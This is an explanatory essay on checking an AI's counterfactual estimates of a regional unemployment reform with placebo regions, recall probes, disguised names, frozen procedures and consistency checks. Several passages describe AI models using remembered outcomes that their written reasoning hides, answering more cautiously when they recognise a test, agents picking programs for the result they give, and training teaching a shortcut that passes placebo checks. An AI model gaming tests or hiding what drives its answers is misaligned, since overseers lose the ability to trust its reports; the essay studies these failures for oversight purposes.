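The placebo results apply to the real question only if the AI uses the same method for both. It might compare the region that had the reform with its neighbours, but answer the placebo questions by recalling that unemployment rarely moves much in two years. Forty good placebo answers would then be evidence about a method the AI didn't use for the reform.

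Asking for the AI's reasoning does not settle whether it used knowledge of the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to forecast events as if they knew nothing after January 2023, although the models had learned the outcomes in training. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything after that date. For the models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of it did not. But the forecasts were much too accurate for models without later knowledge, so the models were using knowledge that their reasoning did not show.

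A better remedy is to make the AI submit a fixed procedure, which the overseer runs herself. A coding agent would submit a program that takes a region, a date and an outcome and returns an estimate. She would run it on all 41 regions, after replacing their names with numbers so that the program can't treat one of them differently. She should also withhold the post-2017 data until the agent has submitted the program. Otherwise the agent could choose a program because of the result it gives, as agents did when they searched for a significant result in data that contained no effect.

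Human researchers have tried this on themselves. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models that read company news can predict share prices. The researchers chose their methods using data from 2025, then froze the analysis plan and its code with a cryptographic hash, a short string that no longer matches if anyone edits the files. A software lock released the 2026 outcomes once, and only to the frozen analyses. Their own model's predictions correlated with price movements at 0.055 and 0.065 in the two quarters used to choose methods. On the sealed 2026 data, the correlation fell to 0.020, which chance could explain.

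Requiring an AI to submit such a plan for a counterfactual question is still largely a proposal. Gunsilius and colleagues reran programs that an agent had written, but the agent had seen the outcomes before writing the programs. A fixed program can also miss events specific to one region. If a large factory closed in the reform's region in 2018, a sensible analyst would take that into account, but a program written for 41 regions probably would not.

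A model that answers from memory has no program to submit, so the overseer can fix the model's version and the exact form of the question, but not how the model processes it. Small changes in the question can greatly affect the answer. Lee and colleagues described a related study to models, with a false finding, before asking for a prediction. Changing only the false finding changed the prediction in 49% of cases.

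### Does it already know what happened?

An AI model's training data may include the unemployment statistics for every region in a placebo test. Suppose one placebo region, which had no reform, had unemployment of 6.1% in 2019. Asked what the figure would have been without a reform, the model can answer correctly by recalling 6.1%. It could do this for all 40 placebo regions without any method for estimating counterfactuals. Recall doesn't help with the region that had the reform, because its recorded figure of 5.2% includes the reform's effect. Accurate placebo answers from this model are therefore no evidence that it can estimate the counterfactual, although the same answers from a program that had never seen the data would be reassuring.

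Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to test for such memories. They gave a model called Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They added up the probabilities it gave to "up" and "down":

recall score = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

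In July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at 0.9999. Across all companies, the average score was well above zero for every year in the training data and fell almost to zero in the first year after the training data ended.

Gao and colleagues then had the model predict share prices from news headlines, and its predictions were more accurate for the companies and dates with high recall scores. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score strengthened the link between prediction and outcome by about a third. In the year after the training data ended, the score made no difference. An overseer could adapt the probe by giving the AI only a region and a year, asking whether unemployment rose or fell, and setting aside the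 placebo questions whose outcomes it can recall.

Recognising a study is weaker evidence of memory than reproducing its numbers. Shao and colleagues checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 could recall the published climate survey they were using it to simulate. It recognised the experiment in all 20 calls, but never gave the right figure when asked for the percentage of Americans reported in the survey's message.

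Lee and colleagues found a similar gap. From a description of the setting, treatment and outcome, Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the title, an author and the journal for 78% of 68 papers, but it was no more likely to get the direction of the effect right for those papers than for the others. The 19 models also didn't do consistently worse on papers issued after August 2025, which they were less likely to have seen. Perhaps the direction of an economic effect is easier to guess than to remember, while a share price on a given day is easier to remember than to guess. Recognizing a study is a reason to suspect that an AI knows the result, but an AI that can't name the study may still have absorbed its findings, so a failure to recognize it is only mildly reassuring.

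Telling the AI to ignore what it knows does not work well. Li and colleagues scored forecasts by squared error, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models did far better on questions resolved before their training ended than on later ones, and an instruction to ignore later knowledge closed only 48% of that gap. Harder later questions alone probably don't explain the gap, because models with different training periods also scored differently on the same questions. On questions from the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped earlier, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have known, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

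### Recent events and disguised names

Researchers have tried three stronger remedies. The most reliable is to ask only about events after the model's training data ends, because the data can't include their outcomes. The overseer may have to wait a year or more for those outcomes, and there are few such events for the newest models. Her real question also concerns 2018, so the AI may answer it by repeating a published evaluation of the reform, which it couldn't do on placebo questions about 2026. Recent placebo questions are therefore best suited to checking an AI's answers about recent reforms.

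Another remedy is to train a model only on text written before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with versions that had seen later text, using each to pick shares from news headlines. For one model, later text raised the average return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and two of the other three models also improved. The difference is an estimate of how much remembering outcomes inflates a model's results. But each date requires a newly trained model, and the models in this comparison are small, so an overseer can't get a leading model's judgement this way.

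The easiest remedy is to disguise the names, which has had mixed results. Dehkordi and colleagues removed company names, people, dates and price movements from news stories, then asked models to pick the company from four in the same industry. Three commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 28%. Models did much worse at identifying disguised stocks in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of AI trading agents. Ten leading models had five guesses to name a stock, and the best succeeded 10.2% of the time, close to chance. Naming a stock is harder than picking one of four, so the two results are not directly comparable.

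*SocietyBench* (2026), which asks models to forecast disguised versions of events such as the American ruling on TikTok, has a more direct check. Restoring the real names and dates improved the models' scores on yes-or-no questions by only 1.0 point on average. Memory may hardly help with these questions, or the models may have recognized the events despite the disguise, in which case the real names would add no new information.

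The details that identify a region are often the ones a good answer needs. In Lee and colleagues' tests, adding a description of the economic setting raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. An overseer who disguised a region thoroughly by leaving out its main industry and size would keep the AI from answering the test from memory, but might also get a worse answer to the real question.

### Recognising the test, and being trained on it

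An AI may also notice that a question is a test and answer it more cautiously than a real one. This makes the test much weaker, even if the AI doesn't notice every time. Suppose an AI reports a false effect on 30% of ordinary questions, but recognises nine out of ten placebo questions and answers zero to those. It then reports a false effect on only 3% of placebo questions, and has about a 30% chance of answering 40 of them without a single false effect. If it recognised none of them, that chance would be less than one in a million.

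To hide which questions are placebos, the overseer would mix them with the real one, use the same format for all of them and keep the key secret. The details have to be realistic, since agents notice oddities in their data. It also helps if she often asks real questions of this kind, because otherwise a batch of 41 questions about regional hiring subsidies could suggest a test.

Training is a more serious problem. If a developer rewards an AI for passing placebo tests, the AI may become better at estimating counterfactuals, or it may just learn to answer "no effect" to anything that resembles a placebo question. The second is easier to learn, and the two look the same on the test. Positive controls limit this shortcut, but an AI could learn to recognise those as well.

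The closest evidence comes from tests of whether an AI's forecasts are logically consistent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. The forecaster became more consistent on the kinds of check used for the adjustment but not on other kinds, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The experiment is only an analogy, because they adjusted the model's answers without retraining it. But it shows that an AI can get better at a check without getting better at what the check is supposed to measure.

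An overseer could respond by keeping the test questions hidden and out of the training data, and by replacing them regularly, since any she publishes may end up in the next model's training data. She could also hold back whole kinds of question. If an AI had trained on placebo regions, she would test it on placebo dates and on outcomes that the reform could not affect. For placebo questions about counterfactuals, these measures are all still proposals. They also depend on the developer's cooperation, because an overseer outside the company can't see what it used in training.

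### Checks of logical consistency

One advantage of Paleka and colleagues' checks over placebo questions is that the overseer can apply them to the real question. If an AI gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the overseer can tell before the result that at least one of those probabilities is wrong. Paleka and colleagues wrote ten rules for catching such inconsistencies and tried them on forecasters built from eight language models. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. For some rules, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but for others it was weak.

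These correlations compare different forecasters. A stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that a particular model's consistent answers are more reliable than its inconsistent ones.

In the invented case, the overseer could ask what unemployment would have been without the reform, how much higher that is than the actual figure, and how the effect divides between men and women. If the AI answered 6.0% and then 0.5 points, she would know something was wrong. But suppose unemployment would have fallen to 5.2% anyway because the national economy was recovering, and the AI credits the whole fall to the reform. It will answer 6.0% and 0.8 points, and its figures for men and women will average out correctly, so all its answers will agree even though the true effect is zero. A placebo region that went through the same recovery without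 a reform could reveal this mistake, provided the AI doesn't already know how that region turned out.
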